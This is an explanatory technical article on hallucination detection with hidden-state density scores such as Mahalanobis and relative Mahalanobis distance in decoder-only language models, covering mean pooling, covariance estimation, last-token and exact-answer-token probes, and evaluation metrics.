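# Token positions and layers in hidden-state density detectors for decoder-only language models

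## What does a hidden-state density detector measure?

A hidden-state density detector uses a language model's internal vectors to estimate how far to trust the model's output. It records these vectors on a set of reference texts and fits a probability distribution to them. It then scores each new output by how far its vectors lie from that distribution, with a higher score indicating a more doubtful output. The method is a form of uncertainty quantification, the part of machine learning that estimates how uncertain a model's predictions are. With language models, it is mainly used to catch hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the source material.

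*LM-Polygraph* (2023), which presents a software library of uncertainty methods, rates density detectors low in both computation and memory use, since the model has already produced the vectors while writing its answer. The user needs access to the model's internals, which many commercial services withhold, and a body of reference text to fit the detector to.

### A grid of vectors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A decoder-only model, such as Llama or Gemma, passes the prompt and response through a single stack of layers and generates the response one token at a time. Each token enters the stack as a vector, and every layer turns that vector into a new one, called a hidden state. In the Qwen2.5 models that *Grounding Probes* (2026) examines, a hidden state has 2,048 numbers in the 3-billion-parameter version and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter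 version. The model uses the hidden state after the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Information moves between positions through attention, a step in each layer that lets one token's vector draw on the vectors of others. In a decoder-only model attention is causal, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes the attention weights as lower-triangular matrices, in which every entry linking a token to a later one is zero.

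The hidden states of the prompt are the same whatever response follows, so a detector cannot use them to distinguish a faithful answer from an unfaithful one to the same prompt. *Grounding Probes* therefore uses only the response positions. Within the response, a token's hidden state cannot depend on later tokens. The final token's hidden state could in principle carry information from every token before it, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

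A response of 50 tokens from a model with 32 layers therefore produces a grid of 1,600 hidden states, with layers as rows and token positions as columns. A density detector can score a single state, such as the last token's at the last layer, average a row into one vector and score that, or score every state in one row or in all rows. Each token can be paired with the states produced by reading it or with those at the previous position, which the model uses to predict it. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), which trains a classifier on hidden states, pairs each generated token with states computed before the model selects it, so that a warning could come before the token appears.

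### From a vector to a distance

Suppose the user has settled on some cells, and each yields a vector $h$ with $d$ numbers. The usual fit is a Gaussian, the multidimensional bell curve, which needs only the mean $\mu$ of the reference vectors and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance (MD) of a new vector is

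$$\mathrm{MD}(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu).$$

Most of the literature doesn't take the square root but still calls the result a distance. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* that MD is the negative log-likelihood of $h$ under the Gaussian, apart from a constant and a factor of two. Ranking outputs by MD therefore ranks them by how improbable they are under the fitted distribution.

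An equivalent form shows what the covariance does. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, rewrite MD as a sum over the independent directions in which the reference data vary:

$$\mathrm{MD}(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\ell_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $\ell_k$ is the offset of $h$ from the mean along direction $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the reference data along it. Take two dimensions, a mean of 0 and a covariance of diag(4, 0.25), so that the reference vectors spread widely along the first axis and very little along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lie two units from the mean. The first scores 2²/4 = 1 and the second 2²/0.25 = 16. A step of two units is one standard deviation in the first direction and four in the second.

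A raw MD means little without a comparison. The average MD over the vectors used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ is exactly $d$, which is 2 in the example and 2,048 for the smaller Qwen model. Most of that total can come from directions that don't help distinguish familiar inputs from foreign ones. Ren and colleagues found this in 2021 when they used an image classifier trained on one collection of photographs (CIFAR-100) to detect pictures from a similar but foreign collection (CIFAR-10). The foreign pictures stood out in the 120 directions of largest variance. In the remaining directions, familiar and foreign pictures scored much the same, and adding those contributions to the total obscured the difference.

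Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD), which subtracts a second distance to a broad background distribution with its own mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(h) = \mathrm{MD}(h;\mu,\Sigma) - \mathrm{MD}(h;\mu_0,\Sigma_0).$$

If the background in the two-dimensional example has mean 0 and covariance diag(4, 4), both points score 1 against it, so their RMDs are 1 − 1 = 0 and 16 − 1 = 15. Subtracting the background score removes the ordinary variation along the first axis and keeps most of the rare step along the second. In the photograph experiment, RMD raised the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) from 75% to 81%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign picture scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random scoring would give 50%.

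For language models, the background is typically a large web corpus such as C4. Ren et al. (2022) interpret a negative RMD as a sign that a text resembles the reference domain and a positive one as a sign that it does not. This interpretation is approximate because RMD subtracts only the distances and omits the term for overall spread in each Gaussian's log-likelihood. In the example, the vector (2, 0) has an RMD of 0, yet it is four times as dense under the tight reference distribution as under the background. The omitted term is the same for every vector, so including it would shift the zero point without changing the ranking.

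Both distances require inverting a covariance matrix, which is hard to do reliably in high dimensions. The covariance matrix for 2,048-number vectors has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate, and it has no inverse if it is estimated from 2,048 or fewer reference vectors. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) found directions with variances around $10^{-12}$ in the text classifiers BERT and RoBERTa, whose vectors have only 768 numbers. An offset of one millionth along such a direction adds 1 to MD. Outliers in the reference data also distort the fit, because they pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the covariance.

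Robust density estimation (RDE) is their answer to both problems. It first projects $h$ onto the $P$ leading components of a kernel principal component analysis, a nonlinear method for keeping the dimensions that account for most of the variation. It then estimates the mean and covariance with the Minimum Covariance Determinant, which searches for the subset of reference vectors with the most compact covariance and so ignores stragglers. If $z$ is the reduced vector and $m$ and $S$ are the robust mean and covariance, the score is the same distance in the smaller space:

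$$\mathrm{RDE}(h) = (z-m)^\top S^{-1} (z-m).$$

In Yoo and colleagues' tests, this method had the best AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. The task was to detect texts that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier, which is quite different from detecting false statements.

Even after all of these repairs, a single Gaussian can fail when the data form several clusters, because it has only one centre. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that the hidden states of a translation model can form such clusters. Suppose half of the reference points lie around −3 and half around 3, each group with variance 1. The fitted mean is 0 and the fitted variance is 10, so the detector rates the empty midpoint as the most normal point, with a score of 0, while the centre of either cluster scores 0.9.

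### Unusual is not the same as wrong

The method began with image classifiers, which can report high confidence on pictures unlike any in their training data. To detect such pictures, *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) fitted one Gaussian to each class, with a shared covariance, and measured the Mahalanobis distance (MD) to the nearest class. For a network trained on the ten object types of CIFAR-10 and tested on pictures of house numbers, this gave an AUROC of 93.9%, against 89.9% for the classifier's own confidence. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) applied the method to text classifiers in dialogue systems, to detect requests that the system was not built to handle. On this task, MD beat Euclidean distance by a wide margin.

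Generated text has no classes, so Ren and colleagues (2022) fitted a single Gaussian to all the examples. They used encoder-decoder models, which read the input in one stack of layers and write the output in another. They averaged the final-layer hidden states of the input into one vector and those of the output into a second, and scored each. Their summarisation model was trained on BBC articles. The output MD distinguished CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.944, and the output RMD did so with 0.958. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the output is under the model, scored 0.424, worse than chance. *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2023) reached similar conclusions for translation, summarisation and question answering, where MD often outperformed ensembles of several models, which require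 far more computation.

These experiments all test whether an input comes from an unfamiliar distribution. They don't establish that a distant output is false, because distance measures how unusual the output is. Any link between distance and error has to be tested separately.

One reason to expect a density score to track errors is that output quality was significantly worse on unfamiliar inputs in every setting that Vazhentsev and colleagues tried in 2023. Their BBC summariser, for example, sometimes produced "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles. Kang and colleagues give a more direct reason to use hidden states, which is that the vectors of hallucinated and factual responses should occupy different regions. A density detector also needs the errors to lie farther from the reference mean than the correct answers do, after scaling by the covariance. If a model's inventions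 tend to be bland and formulaic, they could lie closer to the mean than its correct answers, and the detector would wrongly rate them as more reliable.

There are also reasons to expect the link to fail. A wrong year in a routine sentence about a treaty may produce hidden states much like those of correct years in similar sentences, while a correct answer about an obscure subject may produce unusual ones. *LM-Polygraph* makes the related point that density methods detect only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and miss questions that are ambiguous but otherwise ordinary. Distance also does not always match what people would consider a change of subject. When Ren and colleagues tested a translation model on legal texts, which were supposed to be out-of-domain, RMD on the inputs scored an AUROC of 0.389. The legal texts shared more single words with the training data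 than any other test set did, which may be why the detector scored them as in-domain.

### Density fits and probes

Much of the research on hidden states avoids this question by training classifiers, called probes, to detect errors directly from hidden states labelled correct or incorrect. The probe in *Grounding Probes*, for example, averages the response's hidden states at one layer, standardises and compresses the result, and feeds it to a logistic regression. Together, these steps compute a weighted sum of the averaged vector's coordinates and convert it into a probability.

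A density fit needs no examples of errors, though some versions use correctness labels to choose the reference texts, and others train a regression on the resulting distances. In the two-dimensional example, (0, 2) and (0, −2) both have an MD of 16 because the formula squares every offset, whereas a probe that weights only the second coordinate would put them in opposite classes. A probe can therefore succeed where a density detector fails, if errors are shifted in a consistent direction but not unusually far. Its success shows that the hidden states contain information about correctness, but not that a distance would recover it.

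RMD is somewhat closer to a classifier than MD is. When the reference and background covariances are equal, the squared terms cancel and RMD becomes a weighted sum, as in a linear classifier. In 2022, Ren and colleagues compared RMD on the summarisation inputs with a logistic regression trained to separate reference text from background text. The regression reached an AUROC of 0.997 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 0.828 for RMD. RMD was better at grading degrees of unfamiliarity. It placed other news sources between the BBC and casual dialogue, while the regression's scores for other news and dialogue largely overlapped. The regression's training labels recorded where a text came from, not whether a summary was accurate.

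### Responses, claims and spans

An evaluation must also define what the detector scores. In a response-level evaluation, the detector gives the whole answer one score. Some studies compare that score with a graded measure of quality, and others compare it with a yes-or-no label. *D-Score* (2026) uses a yes-or-no label and defines the task as finding texts with at least one false or unsupported claim.

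A claim is a single checkable statement extracted from a response, and its tokens don't have to be adjacent. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains one claim about her birthplace and one about her prizes, and the words "born in Warsaw" interrupt the second claim. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) represents a claim as a set of token positions. Its benchmark includes several probability-based methods for claims but lists every density method as usable only on whole responses. A span, the third unit, is an unbroken run of tokens that an annotator has marked as hallucinated. If the sentence said she was born in Paris, the span might be just the word "Paris".

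Any detector has to beat the standard cheap baseline, sequence probability, usually abbreviated MSP. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the model's probability for the whole response is the product of its probabilities for each token given what came before, and the uncertainty score is one minus that product:

$$U_{\mathrm{MSP}} = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

For a single claim, MSP is the product of the probabilities of the claim's own tokens. It is known to penalise length. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.59, and twenty give 0.12. MSP also falls when the model splits probability between two wordings of the same fact, even if it is not uncertain about the fact.

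For whole responses the usual yardstick is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). The evaluator discards responses one at a time, most uncertain first, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. The area under this curve is then compared with the areas for a random order and for an oracle that always discards the worst response first:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{detector}} - A_{\mathrm{random}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{random}}}.$$

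A PRR of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means that the detector tends to discard the good responses. Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong answers, and the detector ranks them wrong, right, wrong, right, from most to least doubtful. As the most doubtful answers are removed one at a time, the average quality of those remaining goes from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.5 and 1. For the oracle, the values are 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 1, and for random order they stay at 0.5. Averaging each set of four values gives a PRR of 0.57. PRR also accepts graded quality, such as word overlap with a reference summary. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) still uses it as the primary metric.

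Claims and spans usually have yes-or-no labels, which suit AUROC. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen non-error. The ranking above has an AUROC of 0.75 because three of its four wrong-right pairs are in the correct order. PR-AUC (where PR stands for precision and recall, unlike in PRR) measures how well a detector avoids false alarms as its threshold loosens to catch more errors. Its chance level is the share of errors in the data, so a random detector scores about 0.17 when one claim in six is false. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) compares positions and layers most directly. It reports PRR for responses and both AUROC and PR-AUC for claims, with false claims as the class to find.

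None of these metrics shows whether a detector adds information beyond the model's output probabilities. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tested this by adding hidden states to a strong baseline that combined the output-side information available at inference time. AUROC rose by about 0.004 on open-ended generation and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The experiment used hidden states as extra input and did not test a distance score, but it is still a good reason to look at the baseline before the headline figure.

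## What is lost when a response is averaged into one vector?

The simplest way to score a whole response is to average its token vectors and measure a single distance. For a response of $N$ tokens with hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_N$ at some layer, the averaged vector is

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i,$$

and the mean-pooled score is $\mathrm{MD}(\bar h)$. The reference responses go through the same step, so each one supplies a single vector to the fit, however long it is.

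By default, the LM-Polygraph software library averages a response's last-layer hidden states into one vector. The function that extracts hidden states for its detectors, in the `lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.embeddings` module, has the default settings "mean" for aggregation, "sequence" for level and −1 for layer, which selects the last layer. It also skips padding, the filler tokens that bring the texts in a batch to equal length.

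### How pooled scores perform

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested pooled scores on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using eleven datasets. Each model wrote one response per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token. They evaluated the scores with PRR, measuring response quality by accuracy for the maths and multiple-choice questions and by AlignScore for the other tasks. AlignScore is a trained model's estimate of whether one text supports another. For the summaries and the two medical question sets, they also used ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text.

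| Task | Datasets | Response limit (tokens) | Training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | XSum | 56 | 2,000 |
| Summarisation | SamSum, CNN/DailyMail | 128 | 2,000 |
| Long medical answers | PubMedQA, MedQUAD | 128 | 2,000 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 128 | 408 |
| Maths word problems | GSM8k | 256 | 2,000 |
| Short answers | SciQ, CoQA, TriviaQA | 20 | 5,000 |
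| Multiple choice | MMLU | 3 | 5,000 |

The pooled detectors, MD, RMD and robust density estimation (RDE), had PRRs close to or below zero in most cases, no better than chance. They gave a meaningful ranking only on GSM8k, and even there they did not beat sequence probability, which scored 0.380 with Llama and 0.425 with Gemma. Taking the averaged vector from an inner layer did not fix this. Vashurin and colleagues had already found pooled density scores to be weak in 2024. But the baseline is also erratic, and a score near zero sometimes beats it. On XSum summaries, sequence probability had a PRR of −0.343 with Llama under ROUGE-L.

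*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with older models and labels aimed more directly at hallucination. It compares 46 uncertainty estimators on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, using four datasets. RAGTruth consists of responses written from supplied documents, in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages. PreciseWikiQA tests short factual answers, and LongWiki tests long ones. NonExistentRefusal contains questions about invented entities, and a response counts as an error if it treats the entity as real.

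MD ranked among the bottom five estimators by AUROC in 10 of the 12 dataset-model pairs, RMD in 10 and RDE in 7. An estimator ranked at random would land there in about 1.3 pairs. A low-ranked estimator can still be of some use. On PreciseWikiQA, the family that includes these three did better than chance on average, although two of its five members also use the model's output probabilities.

In the standard pooled set-up described in that study's appendix, Agnimo and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the generated tokens and fitted each detector on 1,000 training examples from the same task. They do not name the layer, but it was probably the last one, because they kept the library's defaults for every setting they do not list. They also took the square root of each distance. This leaves the MD ranking unchanged but can alter the RMD ranking, because RMD subtracts one distance from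 another. Suppose one response has squared distances of 100 from the reference and 81 from the background, and another has 16 and 4. Subtracting the squared distances gives 19 and 12, so the first response looks more doubtful. Subtracting their square roots gives 1 and 2, so the second does.

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that pooled detectors fail because hallucinated responses come from the same model as correct ones and need not look unusual. Their choice of reference data makes this more likely, because a Gaussian fitted to data that contain many hallucinations treats many of them as normal. They don't describe removing hallucinated responses from the training examples, and hallucinations are common in at least one of their datasets, RAGTruth, where Llama 2 13B hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth.

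That cannot be the full explanation if other distances computed from the same hidden states work. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that scoring each token separately beat pooling on every dataset except SamSum, where the methods performed about equally. The pooled score must therefore lack some useful information, either because averaging removes it or because the detector fits the averaged vectors badly.

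### The scatter around the average

The loss from averaging has an exact form when a detector measures single tokens and their average against the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Each token's offset from the reference mean splits into the offset of the average and the token's own deviation from that average:

$$h_i-\mu = (\bar h-\mu) + (h_i-\bar h).$$

Substituting this into the formula for MD and averaging over the tokens produces two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from an average sum to zero, which leaves

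$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{MD}(h_i) = \mathrm{MD}(\bar h) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i-\bar h)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h_i-\bar h).$$

The left side is the average per-token score, or ATMD. It equals the MD of the averaged vector plus the scatter of the tokens around that vector, and a pooled detector discards the scatter. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the vectors (0, 2) and (0, −2) each have an MD of 16. A response made of these two tokens averages to the reference mean, so its pooled score is 0, while its average per-token score is 16. RMD splits the same way, except that its scatter term is the scatter measured against the reference covariance minus the scatter measured against the background covariance.

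In practice, each kind of score uses its own fitted covariance, which is smaller for averaged vectors than for single tokens. If tokens were independent and every response had $N$ of them, the covariance of the averages would be $\Sigma/N$. The pooled score would then be $N$ times the $\mathrm{MD}(\bar h)$ term in the identity, and the ranking would stay the same. Real responses differ in length and their tokens depend on one another, so the identity describes the two scores only approximately.

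The scatter of a response's token vectors may be unrelated to errors. A correct answer that contains a mix of names, dates and quotations may have more scatter than a false one written in uniform language. Whether keeping the scatter helps detect errors depends on how an error changes the token vectors, and especially on how many it changes.

### A short error in a long response

In a simplified example, a response has $N=100$ tokens, and a false detail affects $k=4$ of them. The hidden states have $d=50$ dimensions, and correct tokens are assumed to be independent draws from the reference Gaussian. The error moves each affected token by the same vector $\delta$, whose squared length after scaling by the covariance $\Sigma$ is $D=\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta=30$. Real tokens are not independent, so the numbers below illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate its size in any model.

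A correct token has an average MD of 50 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}=10$. An affected token averages 80, which is three standard deviations higher and fairly easy to notice on its own. The three ways of scoring the response then give different signals:

- Pooling moves the averaged vector by only $(k/N)\delta$, or 4% of the original shift. Averaging also shrinks the noise, since the covariance of the average is $\Sigma/N$. The expected score rises by $N(k/N)^2D=k^2D/N=4.8$, against a standard deviation of 10 for error-free responses. The signal is 0.48 standard deviations.
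- Averaging the per-token scores raises the expected result by $kD/N=1.2$. The standard deviation of an average of 100 independent scores is 1, so the signal is 1.2 standard deviations.
- Averaging the scores of the four affected tokens alone keeps the whole increase of 30, against a standard deviation of 5. The signal is 6 standard deviations, but the user has to know where to look.

With a normal approximation, these signals correspond to AUROCs of about 0.63 for pooling, 0.80 for averaged per-token scores and more than 0.99 for the affected span. The order changes as the error spreads:

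| Score | Signal in standard deviations | $k=4$ | $k=10$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD of the averaged vector | $k^2D/(N\sqrt{2d})$ | 0.48 | 3 | 300 |
| Average of all per-token MDs | $kD/\sqrt{2dN}$ | 1.2 | 3 | 30 |
| Average over affected tokens only | $D\sqrt{k/(2d)}$ | 6 | 9.5 | 30 |

The ratio of the pooled signal to the averaged per-token signal is $k/\sqrt N$, so pooling is more sensitive once the error affects more than $\sqrt N$ tokens, which is 10 in this example. When every token moves the same way, pooling is ten times as sensitive, because averaging reduces the noise and leaves the common shift intact. This helps explain why pooled distances worked so well in Ren and colleagues' experiments on unfamiliar domains. A summary of a foreign news source can differ from the reference in style and subject throughout, while a wrong date may affect only a few tokens.

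The advantage depends on the shifts pointing in the same direction. If the four affected tokens move in perpendicular directions, the squared shift of the average falls to a quarter, and the pooled signal drops from 0.48 to 0.12. The averaged per-token signal stays at 1.2 because each token's distance is squared before averaging. When the shifts are perpendicular, the pooled signal stays below the averaged per-token signal however many tokens are affected.

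Dependence between tokens can make averaging either less or more effective. Neighbouring tokens tend to share noise, so averaging cancels less of it. But attention can also carry the effect of a false word into later hidden states, so an error of four tokens may alter many more than four vectors, which would favour averaging.

Averaging also makes the score depend on length. Suppose that the reference responses in the example all have 100 tokens and the detector scores an entirely correct response of 25 tokens. The shorter response's average has four times the variance, so its expected score is 200 instead of 50. That is 15 standard deviations above the reference mean, compared with 0.48 for the false detail. The effect should be weaker in real text, because features shared by a whole response, such as its topic, do not average out. It could still hurt detection on data like RAGTruth, where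 Llama 2 13B hallucinates more in longer responses, because a detector that gives short responses higher scores would rank many responses in the wrong order.

In the results of Vazhentsev and colleagues, the pooled detectors succeeded only on GSM8k, which allows the longest responses. If dilution were the main cause of their failure elsewhere, they should do best on the shortest responses. MMLU responses have at most three tokens, so by the $k/\sqrt N$ rule, pooling would keep at least 58% of the signal available to averaged per-token scores even if only one token shifted. Pooling still failed to give a meaningful ranking there. On GSM8k, an early mistake may carry through the later steps of a solution and easily affect more than 16 of 256 tokens, in which case pooling would have the advantage over averaged per-token scores. This would reconcile the GSM8k result with the dilution argument,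 but it would not explain the failure on MMLU.

NonExistentRefusal poses a similar problem. An answer that describes an invented animal as if it existed differs from a refusal in most of its words, so averaging should lose little. Yet MD must have ranked in the bottom five for at least one of the three models on this dataset, because it ranked there in all but two of the 12 model-dataset pairs that Agnimo and colleagues tested.

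### Too few vectors for the covariance

Averaging also leaves the detector with very little data to fit. Each hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. With 2,000 averaged vectors, the reference data have no variation in at least 2,097 directions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. With the 408 texts of TruthfulQA, there are at least 3,689 such directions. A per-token fit to 2,000 responses of 100 tokens each would have 200,000 vectors, though tokens from the same response are not independent. Per-token scores might therefore perform better because their covariance is better estimated, even if averaging loses no useful information.

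LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.mahalanobis_distance* adds a small value, called jitter, to the diagonal of the covariance matrix before inverting it. The default candidates are the fifteen powers of ten from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-1}$. A jitter of $\varepsilon$ gives every direction that had zero variance a variance of $\varepsilon$, so the inverse exists and the detector returns a number.

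Whether that number is sensible depends on the jitter $\varepsilon$. A new response will usually differ slightly from the reference responses in directions along which they don't vary. An offset of 0.01 in one such direction adds 0.001 to the score if the jitter is $10^{-1}$, and 100 billion if it is $10^{-15}$. With a very small jitter, the score mostly measures how far a response lies outside the space spanned by the reference responses, and the well-estimated directions contribute little. Jitter solves the numerical problem but doesn't supply the missing information about how correct responses vary.

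Agnimo and colleagues had even fewer vectors. Their three models have hidden states of 4,096 or 5,120 numbers, so 1,000 training examples are too few to give an invertible covariance for any of them. Their poor results for MD and RMD therefore reflect both averaging and a fit that depends on jitter to make the covariance invertible.

The shortage is less severe on four of the datasets that Vazhentsev and colleagues used. They list 5,000 training texts for SciQ, CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU, which is enough for an invertible matrix with Llama. These counts are for their own token-level method, and the pooled detectors may have used a different number. If they used the same number, the results are the opposite of what the sample-size explanation predicts, because the pooled detectors failed on all four datasets with enough texts and worked on GSM8k, which had only 2,000.

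An invertible matrix can still be a poor estimate. Suppose that averaged vectors have a true variance of 1 in each of 4,096 directions. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices, variances estimated from 5,000 independent samples would range from about 0.01 to 3.6. Estimation error alone would make a step of the same size add about 400 times as much to the score in one direction as in another. Reliable estimates would require many times more responses than dimensions.

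RDE is a better test because it compresses the vectors before fitting a covariance. If the only problem were too few vectors to estimate a covariance in 4,096 dimensions, compression should largely fix it. Yet RDE also scored near or below zero outside GSM8k in the experiments of Vazhentsev and colleagues. In those of Agnimo and colleagues, RDE was in the bottom five for 7 pairs and MD for 10, which would be consistent with the covariance causing part of the damage. The test isn't conclusive, because the compression keeps the directions in which the reference data vary most and may discard the ones that reveal an error.

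The sample-size problem and dilution therefore probably both contribute to the failure of pooled scores, but neither fully explains it. Fitting a per-token detector on one randomly chosen token from each reference response would separate their effects directly, because that detector would have as few vectors as the pooled one. Vazhentsev and colleagues report no such control. Their reference data may also have differed between the two kinds of score, since they fitted their main per-token scores only to responses that met a quality threshold and do not say whether they did the same for the pooled scores. On MMLU this difference could matter more than averaging, because for a one-token response the scatter is zero and the pooled and per-token scores are identical unless their fits differ.

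## Does the last token carry the error signal for the whole response?

A detector can read only the hidden state of the response's final token instead of averaging across tokens. Trained probes find a usable error signal there, but they usually find a stronger one at the tokens that state the answer. The signal at the final token weakens when the model keeps writing after it has answered. It is much less clear whether a Mahalanobis distance would find either signal, because the experiments on token position use probes or other scores.

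### How an early error could reach the last token

Only the final token in a response can attend to every other token. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) gives this as the reason earlier work most often uses the final token.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put the argument into a formula. They treat the hidden state of token $j$ as a running total of the contributions $u_k$ made by each token so far:

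$$h_j \approx h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{j} u_k.$$

If error contributions accumulate in the hidden state from token to token, the last token contains every contribution in full. The average over $N$ tokens gives the contribution from token $k$ a weight of only $1-(k-1)/N$, because the earlier positions do not include it. In a 100-token response, a mistake at token 90 has a weight of 0.11 in the average and 1 in the last token.

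Treating the last token's hidden state as a running total of the response's errors is a generous assumption. Information from earlier positions reaches it only through attention, which weights those positions unequally, according to what helps the model predict the next token. If a wrong date in the first sentence has no bearing on how the last sentence ends, little information about it needs to reach the final position.

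In the previous section's example, a false detail moved four of 100 tokens by three standard deviations of a single token's MD. If the last token inherits a fraction $a$ of those tokens' hidden-state offset, its signal is $3a^2$ standard deviations, because MD squares the offset. This exceeds the mean-pooled score's signal of 0.48 only if $a$ is above 0.4, and the 1.2 from averaging per-token scores only if $a$ is above about 0.63. Using the last token does, however, avoid pooling's bias against short responses.

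The final token is often a full stop or an end marker, and its hidden state may mostly reflect that. Even a perfect last-token score is one number for the whole response, so if one of ten facts in a biography is wrong, the score can flag the biography but can't identify the fact.

### SAPLMA and EigenScore

Two early detectors did much to establish the practice of reading the last token. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), a probe made of a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell gave true and false statements to two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and trained a separate probe on each of layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth. Some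 of the intermediate layers worked best.

The model read these statements but did not write them. A short statement ends soon after the words that make it true or false, so it is an easy case for the last token. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) later applied the method to the final token of true and false statements. *LUMOS* (2026) applied it to multiple-choice questions, scoring the final token of the question joined to each option and picking the option with the highest score. However, Lu and colleagues describe SAPLMA as averaging over all tokens, so results published under that name do not all come from the same position.

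EigenScore, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, proposed, needs no labels. It samples $K$ answers to the same question and measures how much they differ inside the model. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer becomes one column of a matrix $Z$. The score is

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det\left(Z^\top J Z + \alpha I\right),$$

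where $J$ subtracts from each vector the mean of its own coordinates and $\alpha$ is a small constant that keeps the determinant above zero. Take two answers whose centred vectors have length 1, with $\alpha = 0.001$. If the vectors are identical, the score is about −3.1, and if they are perpendicular, it is about 0. A higher score means that the answers disagree more.

EigenScore uses a covariance matrix to compare the answers with one another. It isn't a density detector, because it doesn't compare them with reference text. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a low score. Chen and colleagues try to reduce such overconfident answers by truncating extreme values in the hidden states.

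### The tokens that state the answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested whether the last token is the right position for detecting errors. They had two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answer questions from ten datasets, without restricting the length of the answers. They trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct, using separate validation data to choose the best layer for each token position.

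Their new position was the "exact answer" tokens, which they define as the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", these are the tokens of "Hartford". A second language model finds them. The table gives AUROC for the two instruction-tuned models on three of the datasets: TriviaQA, Winobias (which tests for gender stereotypes) and a set of maths questions. The last row uses the lowest logit among the answer tokens instead of a probe. A logit is the raw number that the model converts into a probability.

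| Position or score | Mistral: TriviaQA | Winobias | Maths | Llama: TriviaQA | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, second-last token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Probe, last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, last exact-answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
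| Lowest logit, exact-answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Moving the probe from the last token to the answer raised AUROC in all six columns, by 0.02 to 0.18. Part of the error signal is therefore either absent from the last token or present in a form that a linear probe can't use. On Mistral's TriviaQA answers and Llama's maths answers, even the untrained logit score at the answer beat the trained probe at the last token. Probing the second-to-last token, which would avoid a final end marker, made no consistent difference.

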